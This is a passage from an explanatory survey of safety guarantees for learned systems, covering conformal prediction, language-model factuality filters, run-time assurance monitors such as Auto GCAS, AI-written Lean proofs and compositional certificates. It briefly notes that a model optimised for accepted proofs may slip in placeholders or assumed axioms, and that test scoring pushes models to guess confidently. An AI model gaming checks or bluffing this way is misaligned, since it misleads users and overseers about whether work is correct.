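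Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) asked whether it would help to settle for a weaker guarantee, 90 percent coverage for every group of inputs that makes up at least 1 percent of cases. Because all the misses might fall in one such group, the overall miss rate can't exceed 0.1 percent. They proved that no method can do much better than ordinary conformal prediction with 99.9 percent coverage, which usually produces much larger prediction sets than 90 percent coverage does.

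These theorems apply to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. If engineers choose the groups in advance, such as images with and without shadows, they can calculate a separate margin for each group from its calibration images. Both groups then get 90 percent coverage, as long as each has enough images. Engineers can also divide each error by a second network's estimate of how difficult the image is, which makes the circle larger for difficult images. This often makes coverage more even, but doesn't guarantee it for any single image. The separate margins require someone to have realised that shadows matter, which supports the sceptics' claim that specifications and data are the bottleneck.

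### When conditions change

Suppose 40 percent of the images have shadows in winter. If the circle keeps its old radius, its coverage falls to $0.6 \times 94 + 0.4 \times 14 = 62$ percent. The theorem no longer applies because the winter images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. Consecutive frames in flight aren't exchangeable either, since each command affects the next image.

Engineers can restore the guarantee if they know how the mix of images has changed. Shadowed images have grown from 5 to 40 percent of the total, so engineers count each shadowed calibration image eight times as heavily and each of the others about 0.63 times as heavily. The weighted method brings coverage back to 90 percent, but only if the network's errors on shadowed images are the same in winter as before, and longer winter shadows could make those errors worse.

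Fresh calibration data would also work. Göring and colleagues also obtained guarantees on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs with the same categories as ImageNet, by building and testing their classifier on labelled images from the new collection. For the best model, the guaranteed error rose from 23.1 percent on ImageNet to 43.0 percent on ImageNet-V2. On this basis, they describe their guarantees as extending to distribution shift. The second guarantee is valid for the new photographs, but nobody could have derived it from the old ones.

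*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) gives a simple proof that test results alone can't reveal this kind of weakness. Two models can be identical except that one gives a large weight to an input that is always zero in the test data, such as a warning signal that never went off. They will have the same accuracy and coverage in every test on that data, but if the signal goes off in use, one of them may fail badly. To find the difference beforehand, an inspector would have to look inside the models or test them on other data.

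### Adjusting the margin during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeable data altogether. Their method adjusts the margin after every prediction. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $a_t$ the rate the program currently aims for, and $m_t$ equal to 1 if the set at step $t$ missed the truth and 0 otherwise. Then

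$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $a_t$, which makes the next set larger, and each success lets the sets shrink slightly.

Adding up the changes over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \;-\; \alpha \;=\; \frac{a_1 - a_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

If $a_t$ falls below 0, the program returns the set of all possible answers, which can't miss, so $a_t$ rises again. If $a_t$ exceeds 1, the program returns an empty set, which always misses, so $a_t$ falls. Therefore $a_t$ always stays within $\gamma$ of the range from 0 to 1, and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. With $\alpha = a_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the miss rate over 10,000 frames is within 1.8 percentage points of 10 percent. This holds for any sequence of images, even one chosen by an opponent.

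However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. A program that ignored the camera could repeatedly return the whole airfield nine times and then an empty set once, and its miss rate would be exactly 10 percent. Starting from $a_t = 0.1$, the drone's circle could also miss on 23 frames in a row, about three quarters of a second at 30 frames a second, before the program returned the whole airfield.

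The method also needs the true answer after each prediction. A power company that forecasts tomorrow's demand will have the actual figure the next day. But a drone in flight uses a camera to estimate its position because the true position isn't available.

### Removing doubtful claims from a chatbot's answer

An open question has too many correct answers to list, so researchers have adapted conformal prediction to language models by deleting claims from the model's answers. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this approach. A program splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for example by checking how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question again.

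To calibrate the filter, people mark the claims in 99 answers as true or false. For each answer, the program records the highest confidence score of any false claim, or zero if every claim is true. It uses the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers as its threshold. In a new answer, it deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold. By the same argument about ranks, the remaining claims are all true with probability at least 90 percent.

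Mohri and Hashimoto reported correctness guarantees of 80 to 90 percent while keeping most of the original content. But deleting individual claims can break a chain of reasoning, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) therefore requires every remaining step to follow from the other remaining steps. On mathematics problems, the method achieved 90 percent correctness under this stricter standard and kept at least 80 percent of the claims.

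Such figures depend heavily on the model and the questions. If 85 percent of a model's answers are already free of errors, the filter only has to repair another 5 in every 100 answers. The figures also depend on whoever marks the claims, since the filter treats a false claim marked as true as if it were true.

The guarantee is again an average, so it can hold even if answers about common illnesses are nearly always right and answers about rare ones are often wrong. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, also found that filters can delete many accurate and valuable claims. Their method gives a weaker guarantee for difficult questions instead of deleting most of the answer. A user may well prefer an answer with a stated 70 percent chance of containing no errors to an empty answer that is certain to contain none.

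### Why language models guess

A conformal filter counts an empty answer as correct, but most tests of language models mark "I don't know" as wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test scoring is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence.

The first argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It relates writing a valid answer to the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Under certain conditions, including a mild form of calibration, a model's rate of false answers is at least about twice its error rate on the judging task.

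Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthday questions wrong, because the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared. A system can still avoid giving false answers by declining to answer.

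Their second argument explains why later training doesn't fix the problem. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is better than an admission of ignorance. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

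points from answering, which is positive only if $p > t$.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. The older model was slightly more accurate, but with $t = 0.5$, each wrong answer loses one point, so on 100 questions it would score −51 and the newer one −4. A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both, although the two real models might have declined more often if told about the penalty.

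## Guarding a learned system with a small trusted checker

A network that is right 99 percent of the time will still sometimes give a dangerous command. Engineers can guard against this by putting a trusted checker between the network and the machine. The checker is a small, separately verified program that accepts, alters or rejects each command the network proposes. The network itself needs no proof, even if it has a trillion parameters or changes every week, because the checker's proof covers every command the network could give.

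Control engineers call this run-time assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say it is emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, and should not use run-time assurance where a simple controller would do.

### Switching to a simpler controller

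In the Simplex design, a monitor watches the machine's state and the network's commands. When a limit is near, the monitor hands control to a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified.

Suppose a network drives a car towards a wall at $v = 10$ metres a second. The car must stop at least 2 metres from the wall, and its brakes can slow it by $a = 5$ metres a second every second. Full braking takes $v^2/2a = 10$ metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another metre before the next check, so the monitor must start braking when the wall is 13 metres away.

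A car that is 3 metres from the wall at the same speed has not broken the rule yet, but nothing can stop it from doing so. The safe states are therefore only those from which the fallback can keep the rule from then on. With $d$ for the distance to the wall, these are the states where

$$d \ge 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^2 \le 2a\,(d-2)$$

Few machines have a formula this simple. A region of attraction proved with a Lyapunov function can serve as the safe set, but these functions are hard to find for large systems. Many monitors instead repeatedly simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state during operation. They check that it breaks no limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at constant height. Simulating one manoeuvre is far easier than proving something about every state, but a simulation that checks only some moments could miss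 a violation between them.

Researchers have relaxed the original design. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in the traditional version keeps control for good once it takes over. The paper's version retrains the network on what went wrong and later gives control back to it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to verify the fallback in advance. Its monitor checks the fallback's plan during operation, so the fallback can be a neural network too. In a case study on groups of F-16 fighters, the method provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

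### Changing the command as little as possible

A hard switch can be rough on passengers and machinery, especially if control jumps back and forth. A control barrier filter intervenes gradually. Engineers choose a safety function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive exactly when the state $x$ is acceptable, and the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

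The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly far from the limit, more slowly as $h$ approaches zero, and not at all at zero. It implies $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a system that starts with $h \ge 0$ never crosses the limit. This is weaker than the requirement for a Lyapunov function, because the system has to stay within bounds but need not approach any target.

For a slow vehicle that must stop 2 metres from a wall, let $h = d-2$. If the vehicle moves at speed $v$ towards the wall, then $\dot h = -v$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the condition becomes

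$$v \;\le\; 0.5\,(d-2)$$

The limit is 4 metres a second at a distance of 10 metres, 1 metre a second at 4 metres, and zero at 2 metres. Suppose the network asks for 3 metres a second all the way to the wall. The filter leaves the command alone until the vehicle is 8 metres away, then lowers it just enough to meet the limit. In general, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

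$$\min_u \;\|u - u_{\text{net}}\|^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $u_{\text{net}}$ is the network's command and $u$ is the one the machine receives. For many machines, $\dot h$ depends linearly on $u$, and a computer can solve this problem very quickly.

The calculation for the wall assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. At 102 metres, the rule allows 50 metres a second, but a car that brakes at 5 metres a second squared would need 250 metres to stop from that speed. Following the rule exactly requires the vehicle to slow at a rate of $0.5v$, which these brakes can do only at speeds of 10 metres a second or less. Adding a speed limit of 10 metres a second makes the filter's proof valid for this car.

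### What happened in flight

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a Simplex monitor that guards human pilots on American fighter aircraft, has the best in-service record of run-time assurance. It compares a simulated recovery manoeuvre with a map of the terrain. At the last moment when the manoeuvre would still work, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic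 recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command.

A barrier filter has also flown on a full-sized fighter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their filter, Guardrails, doesn't solve an optimisation problem. It blends the pilot's command with a fallback command that turns the aircraft around at constant height:

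$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ measures how safely the simulated fallback manoeuvre would end, and $\beta$ sets how late the filter intervenes. The fallback has complete control at the edge of the safe set and almost none far inside it.

The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the force on the aircraft and pilot in multiples of gravity). Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. An earlier version stopped a small drone flying at over 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed a virtual fence.

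The filter did not quite keep every limit in every test. The load factor was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4, but it overshot by a fraction of a unit because the actuators' response was more complicated than the model assumed. Rohrs exposed the same kind of modeling error in self-tuning controllers, although here it did little harm. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits, and the filter intervened earlier than necessary above the floor. Singletary runs a company that develops such safety technology commercially, so independent replication would be useful.

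These flights had a human at the controls. The proof doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands, but a learned controller may stay near the limits for longer, or change its commands faster, than a test pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related filter over a neural network trained by trial and error, but only in a simulation of the X-62. For a planned flight test of a neural-network wingman, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) called for both a filter and a human safety pilot who could take over at any time.

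### What the checker has to know

A checker can enforce a limit only if its estimate of the machine's position is accurate. If the vehicle's distance sensor reads 1 metre too far, the filter allows a speed of $0.5(d-1)$, and the vehicle stops 1 metre from the wall instead of 2. If the sensor reads 3 metres too far, the filter still allows half a metre per second when the vehicle hits the wall.

Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, according to AFRL. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a faulty navigation unit must not cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Separate tests therefore monitor the sensors and computers, and the system does not intervene if a sensor or computer it needs has failed.

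The hovering drone has a harder problem, because a learned network estimates its position. Suppose a shadow shifts the estimate by 60 centimetres when the drone is exactly above the pad. The filter calculates that the drone is outside its half-metre limit and pushes it away from the pad, even though it has a valid proof for every step. Nobody has the true answer during operation, which *Science of Safe AI* lists as the general limitation of run-time monitoring.

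If engineers could prove that the estimate is never off by more than 10 centimetres, the filter could keep the estimated position within 40 centimetres of the centre, and the true position would stay within 50. Existing methods can't supply such a bound for a camera network, because verifiers cover only tiny neighbourhoods of single images and conformal prediction holds only on average. The drone could instead use a second sensor, such as a satellite receiver or a radio beacon on the pad, which would require no new theorem. That works wherever a simple sensor can measure what the safety function needs, but no simple sensor can measure whether the object ahead is a child or a plastic bag.

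The filter also needs a model of how the machine and its surroundings move. If the wall is really a lorry that may reverse at up to 1 metre a second, the two can close the gap faster than the filter expects. Engineers can allow for this by planning for the worst disturbance, which changes the limit to

$$v \;\le\; 0.5\,(d-2) - 1$$

At a distance of 10 metres, the vehicle may now approach at no more than 3 metres a second, and at 4 metres it must stop. If it is any closer, it must back away, whether or not the lorry moves. The guarantee still fails if the lorry reverses at 2 metres a second. Assuming a larger disturbance makes the guarantee cover more cases but restricts the network's actions more.

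Finally, the fallback itself has to be safe. A car can usually brake to a stop safely, although not on a railway crossing. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to end in something it can keep doing, such as flying in circles, which it can do only until the fuel runs out. For a program that recommends drug doses, giving no dose and giving the usual dose can both be unsafe.

Needless interventions can be dangerous too. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot warned that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out when an intervention would count as a nuisance, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5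 seconds remained. A stability proof could not produce such a threshold, which comes from experiments with people.

### Checking proofs instead of commands

The same division of labour works for software and mathematics. A language model uses a formal language such as Lean to write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small proof checker verifies every step of the proof. If the proof relies on a false lemma, the checker rejects the proof and the user loses only some computing time. The model can try again without the time pressure of a moving car, which needs a replacement for a rejected command within a fraction of a second.

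This method was rare for a long time because writing the proofs took so much labour. The best-known example is seL4, the small operating-system core that later flew on the American helicopter. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that designing and writing the core took about 2.2 person-years. Proving that its 8,700 lines of C code met their specification took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into reusable tools and libraries. The proof was some 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of code. It uncovered 144 defects, while earlier testing had found 16. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new core to take about six person-years.

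AI models have begun to take over this work. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether off-the-shelf models could write programs with proofs from 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus (an extension of the programming language Rust) and Lean. On an older and easier task, adding missing proof hints to finished Dafny programs, the best models' success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 Lean tasks, with one attempt at each.

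Models did better at competition mathematics. Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance described in December 2025, proved 88 percent of the problems in PutnamBench, drawn from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 competition within nine hours. In January 2026, Numina-Lean-Agent was reported to have solved all 12, using the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.5 to write the Lean proofs. This fits ARIA's decision to stop paying for specialised proof-writing models.

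| Task | Language | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program and proof from a given specification (Bursuc and colleagues) | Dafny | 82% |
| Program and proof from a given specification (Bursuc and colleagues) | Verus | 44% |
| Program and proof from a given specification (Bursuc and colleagues) | Lean | 27% |
| Proof that a program is correct, one attempt (VERINA, o4-mini) | Lean | 3.6% |
| Undergraduate competition problems (Seed-Prover 1.5) | Lean | 88% |
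| PhD-level algebra problems (Seed-Prover 1.5) | Lean | 33% |

The rates for different languages are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Dafny passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver. This makes proofs easier to write, but the user then has to trust the solver, which is a much larger program than Lean's core checker. Several generations of models have come out since these figures were measured, so current models probably do better. Most of the programming tasks were short functions, so a high success rate on them doesn't show that a model could verify 8,700 lines of interdependent code.

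A checker must also reject proofs that take shortcuts. Lean lets users mark an unfinished step with a placeholder or assume a statement as a new axiom, and a model optimized to produce accepted proofs may do either. The final check therefore has to list everything the proof assumes.

### When a proof meets the wrong specification

Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers $a$ and $b$, but its specification requires only that the result be at least $a$ and at least $b$. A program that returns $|a|+|b|$ meets this specification, so the checker rightly accepts the proof even though the program is useless. The specification should also have required the result to equal $a$ or $b$.

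Experts make subtler mistakes of this kind. The developers of CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions, proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it with randomly generated programs. For some of them, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction that contained the number −44,432. The field for that number has 16 bits and can hold nothing below −32,768. The developers' formal description of the PowerPC processor had left out this limit, so the proof treated an impossible instruction as valid. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, but no proof guaranteed that it would.

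The same tests also provide good evidence for verification. Yang and colleagues found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers they tested, including widely used ones. In about six years of processor time, they found no case where the verified part of CompCert translated a program wrongly, apart from errors caused by gaps in the specification, like this one.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, but none was an error in the protocols that the developers had verified. Most arose where the verified code interacted with the network, the disk or the operating system, which did not behave as the developers had assumed. For these systems, better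 assumptions and ordinary testing would have helped more than stronger proof methods.

A case much like Levine's imaginary tool for proving inequalities has already occurred in AI-written mathematics. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 on a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of certain given numbers. The version Aristotle proved counts 1 as a power, which makes the problem much easier. The proof left open a harder version, from a 1996 paper, that does not count 1. Lean had checked every step, but only people who knew the problem's history could notice that the proof was of the easier version.

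Models can write specifications too, but they are not yet reliable at it. In VERINA's tests, o4-mini wrote correct code for 61 percent of the tasks but a sound and complete specification for only 51 percent. A sound specification accepts no wrong result, and a complete one accepts every right result. The scoring relied on reference specifications and test cases that people had written for each task. For a new program, someone has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

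## Why separate guarantees do not add up to a safe system

A system as a whole can lack a guarantee even when every part has a valid one and people agree that each part's specification describes what they want. This is because the guarantee for one part may not establish what the guarantee for the next part assumes.

### A camera and a controller

Suppose the drone's camera takes 10 frames a second. For each frame, conformal prediction gives a set of positions that contains the true one with 95 percent probability. Engineers have proved that the controller keeps the drone within half a metre of the pad's centre as long as every set contains the true position.

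Both guarantees are valid, but together they guarantee almost nothing. In a one-minute flight of 600 frames, about 30 sets miss. If the misses were independent, the probability of a minute without any would be

$$0.95^{600} \approx 4\times10^{-14}$$

On average, the first miss would come after two seconds, and the controller's proof does not apply from then on.

Engineers could ask for fewer misses. The probability of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the probabilities for the separate frames, however the misses depend on each other. This is called a union bound. To keep the total below 1 percent, the miss rate per frame must be at most

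$$\frac{0.01}{600} = \frac{1}{60{,}000}$$

Conformal prediction needs about 60,000 calibration images to guarantee that rate, and the margin then equals the largest error on any of them. One badly misread image would make every prediction set in flight too large for the controller. A one-hour flight would need 3.6 million calibration images.

Even 60,000 images would not be enough if they came from flights that engineers steered by hand. In use, the controller determines where the drone goes and therefore what the camera sees. If the network's errors near the pad's left edge make the drone drift left, the drone spends more time where the network is worst. The frames captured in flight are then not exchangeable with the calibration images.

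Engineers can avoid this problem by calibrating on whole flights. They record the largest position error in each of 99 separate one-minute flights. If conditions stay the same, there is a 99 percent probability that the largest error in the next flight will be no larger than the worst of these 99. This holds however the frames within a flight depend on each other. The 99 flights contain 59,400 frames, almost as many as before. The controller must also fly the same way afterwards, because if it adjusts its steering to the new margin, the old flights no longer represent the new ones.

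However, the same 99 flights would support an equally strong guarantee without the stability proof. Engineers could record the drone's greatest distance from the pad in each flight, and the next flight would stay within the largest recorded distance with 99 percent probability. The stability proof adds to this guarantee only in conditions the test flights did not cover, such as stronger gusts or a different starting point. But the camera's images are different in those conditions, so the camera's guarantee no longer holds.

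### Where the guarantees fail to meet

The drone shows four general mismatches between guarantees for learned parts and the proofs that rely on them.

| Mismatch | What the network's guarantee covers | What the controller's proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average against worst case | 95 percent of frames, on average | A correct set in every frame |
| Fixed data against feedback | Images like those collected earlier | Whatever images the drone's own motion produces |
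| Fixed model against continued learning | One trained network | Every later version, if the network keeps learning |
| Pixels against meaning | Small changes in pixel values | The pad's position in shadow, snow or fresh paint |

The last mismatch is the hardest to express in mathematics. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that concern meaning, because there is no formula for them. For example, a pilot understands "the pad is in view", but it can't be written as a simple condition on 150,528 pixel values.

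Engineers often respond to an unreliable part by adding another. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the usual calculation. If two parts each fail at most once in $n$ cases and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in $n^2$ cases. Two sensors that each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 frames would then both miss it once in a million.

Sensor failures are often not independent, though it is easy to assume they are. Suppose two sensors each miss an obstacle in 1 in 1,000 frames overall. If 1 percent of frames are foggy and each sensor misses the obstacle in 5 percent of those, each must miss it in about 1 in 2,000 clear frames. Even if the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss the obstacle in about 1 in 40,000 frames, which is 25 times as often as multiplying their overall rates predicts. Without any assumption about dependence, engineers can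 conclude only that both miss it in at most 1 in 1,000 frames.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a single error rate for a vision system is enough only if its failures are independent of failures elsewhere. Otherwise, engineers need a separate error estimate for each input, which is much harder to get.

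### Contracts between the parts

Computer scientists have long had a method for combining proofs about parts, called assume–guarantee reasoning. Each part gets a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Let $\varphi$ describe the acceptable internal states of a part, $\alpha$ its assumption and $\gamma$ its guarantee. If the part moves from state $s$ to state $u(s,i)$ on input $i$ and outputs $v(s)$, it meets its contract when

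$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s))$$

A part that starts in an acceptable state stays in one as long as its inputs satisfy its assumptions, and in every acceptable state its output satisfies its guarantee.

For the drone, the vision system might guarantee an error of at most 10 centimetres, assuming the drone is within a metre of the pad. The controller might guarantee to keep the drone within half a metre, assuming the error is at most 10 centimetres. Each contract relies on the other, but the argument isn't circular because it moves forward in time. The drone starts within half a metre of the pad, so the first estimate is accurate to within 10 centimetres, and the controller can then keep the drone within half a metre at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

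Contracts can greatly reduce the computation needed for verification. With ten slices per variable, splitting a system of 12 state variables into two parts of six cuts the number of boxes to check from a trillion to two million.

Capucci and Myers (2026) prove a general version of this rule in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which ARIA funded. If every part meets its contract, and the parts' guarantees together with the whole system's assumptions imply everything each part assumes, then the connected system meets its own contract. Their framework covers ordinary state machines, machines with random behaviour, and systems of differential equations, for which it gives a way to combine Lyapunov functions. They present it as abstract algebra and leave practical tools to later work.

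Stability contracts also need numbers, because two stable parts can form an unstable loop. Suppose that in the long run the estimate is off by at most $e = 0.05 + 0.2x$ metres when the drone stays within $x$ metres of the pad, and that the controller keeps it within $0.1 + 2e$ metres. Then

$$x \;\le\; 0.1 + 2\,(0.05 + 0.2x) \;=\; 0.2 + 0.4x$$

which gives $x \le 0.33$. If the error instead grows as $0.6x$, the same substitution gives $x \le 0.2 + 1.2x$, which every distance satisfies. Both contracts still hold, but they no longer set any limit on how far the drone drifts. Control engineers have known this condition, the small-gain theorem, since the 1960s.

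Somebody also has to find suitable contracts. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) gives a method for networks of linear systems in which every part may affect every other. It describes designing contracts as much harder than using given ones, especially when the reasoning is circular, as it is for the drone.

The drone's main difficulty is still that nobody can prove that the vision system meets its contract. If the system meets it in only 95 percent of frames, the reasoning that relies on the contract fails at the first frame that violates it.

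### Certificates that allow for chance

One bad frame does not usually crash a real drone, because the drone moves very little in a tenth of a second and the next few good frames can correct the error. A better proof would take this into account.

Let $V$ measure how far the drone is from its target state. Suppose a correct set lets the controller reduce $V$ by 20 percent, while a miss increases it by up to 50 percent. The drone starts at $V = 1$ and leaves its permitted area at $V = 100$. If the next set misses with probability at most 5 percent *whatever has happened so far*, then

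$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}\big] \;\le\; (0.95\times0.8 + 0.05\times1.5)\,V_t \;=\; 0.835\,V_t$$

A quantity like $V$, whose expected next value is never higher than its current one, is called a supermartingale, the random counterpart of a Lyapunov function. Gamblers who start with £1 and play only fair or unfavourable games, without going into debt, have at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching £100. If the chance were higher, they could make a profit on average by stopping at £100. The same reasoning, known as Ville's inequality, shows that the drone has at most a 1 percent chance of leaving its area, however long it flies. Applying the argument to $V^6$, whose expected value also falls, lowers the bound to $10^{-12}$.

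The 95 percent camera would therefore be good enough if the 5 percent limit held at every moment, but conformal prediction limits only the average miss rate. Twelve misses in a row, perhaps while a shadow crosses the pad, could multiply $V$ by $1.5^{12} \approx 130$ and carry the drone out of its area in 1.2 seconds, even if the camera is right in 95 percent of frames overall. A theorem that combines the two parts exists, but it needs a stronger guarantee from the camera than conformal prediction can give without further assumptions.

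Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that could help. It groups a network's past decisions into boxes of similar inputs and accepts a new decision only if the input falls in a box where the network has done well. If a box chosen beforehand contains 1,000 independent past inputs and the network made no errors on them, its error rate in that box is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. This gives an error rate for each kind of situation, but not for each moment. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining these results into one guarantee to later work. The drone's own motion could still change which images fall in a box.

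Where the random behaviour is known, researchers already train and check such certificates. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2021) used neural networks as supermartingales to prove stability. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024) extended the approach to systems that move continuously. They train a network on samples of the system's average motion and the strength of its random disturbances, then verify the network by passing intervals through it. This proves a probability that the system reaches a target region, avoids forbidden ones and stays in the target. One example is a pendulum that a neural network balances against random forces.

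*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) covers requirements over unlimited time, such as returning to a charging station again and again. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects certificates with the estimates of future reward that a program learns by trial and error. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers checking certificates while a system operates, which matters when real disturbances may differ from the assumed ones.

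The pendulum proof combines learning, stability and stated uncertainty, so the claim that no mathematics joins all three is false if taken literally. The claim is more plausible for systems of useful size, especially those that rely on camera images.

### Learning a certificate from data

The method of Neustroev and colleagues requires equations for the system. In *LUCID*, Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that needs only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state. They say it is the first tool to give quantified safety guarantees for unknown random systems from such data alone.

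LUCID looks for a function $B \ge 0$ that is at most $\eta$ on every starting state and at least 1 on every unsafe state, and whose expected value rises by at most $c$ in each step. After $T$ steps, the expected value of $B$ is at most $\eta + cT$. An argument like the gambling one then limits the probability of ever having reached an unsafe state:

$$P_{\text{safe}} \;\ge\; 1 - (\eta + cT)$$

The tool builds $B$ out of sine and cosine waves and estimates its expected change from the data. It then checks the conditions on a finite grid of states. Because the waves can't change abruptly between grid points, conditions that hold at those points with a suitable safety margin also hold at the states in between.

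| Simulated system | Steps | Certified probability of safety | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one variable | 15 | 93.07% | 1 second |
| Nonlinear, two variables (Barr₂) | 5 | 63.17% | 4 min 38 s |
| Nonlinear, two variables (Barr₃) | 5 | 51.63% | 3 min 20 s |
| Overtaking car with a neural controller | 5 | 53.66% | 93 min 56 s |

Direct simulation from selected starting states found these systems safe about 95 to 100 percent of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since simulation tests single starting states and LUCID's bound covers a whole region of them. But the bound is clearly very cautious. The linear system follows

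$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is random noise with variance 0.01. It starts within 0.5 of zero and becomes unsafe at 0.9. Even from the worst starting state, reaching 0.9 in the first step would take noise of 6.5 standard deviations. The true probability of failure within 15 steps is below one in a billion, compared with the certified limit of 7 percent. That limit also grows with every step. With the published values, $\eta = 0.006$ and $c = 0.004$, it passes 100 percent after 248 steps, or 25 seconds at ten steps a second.

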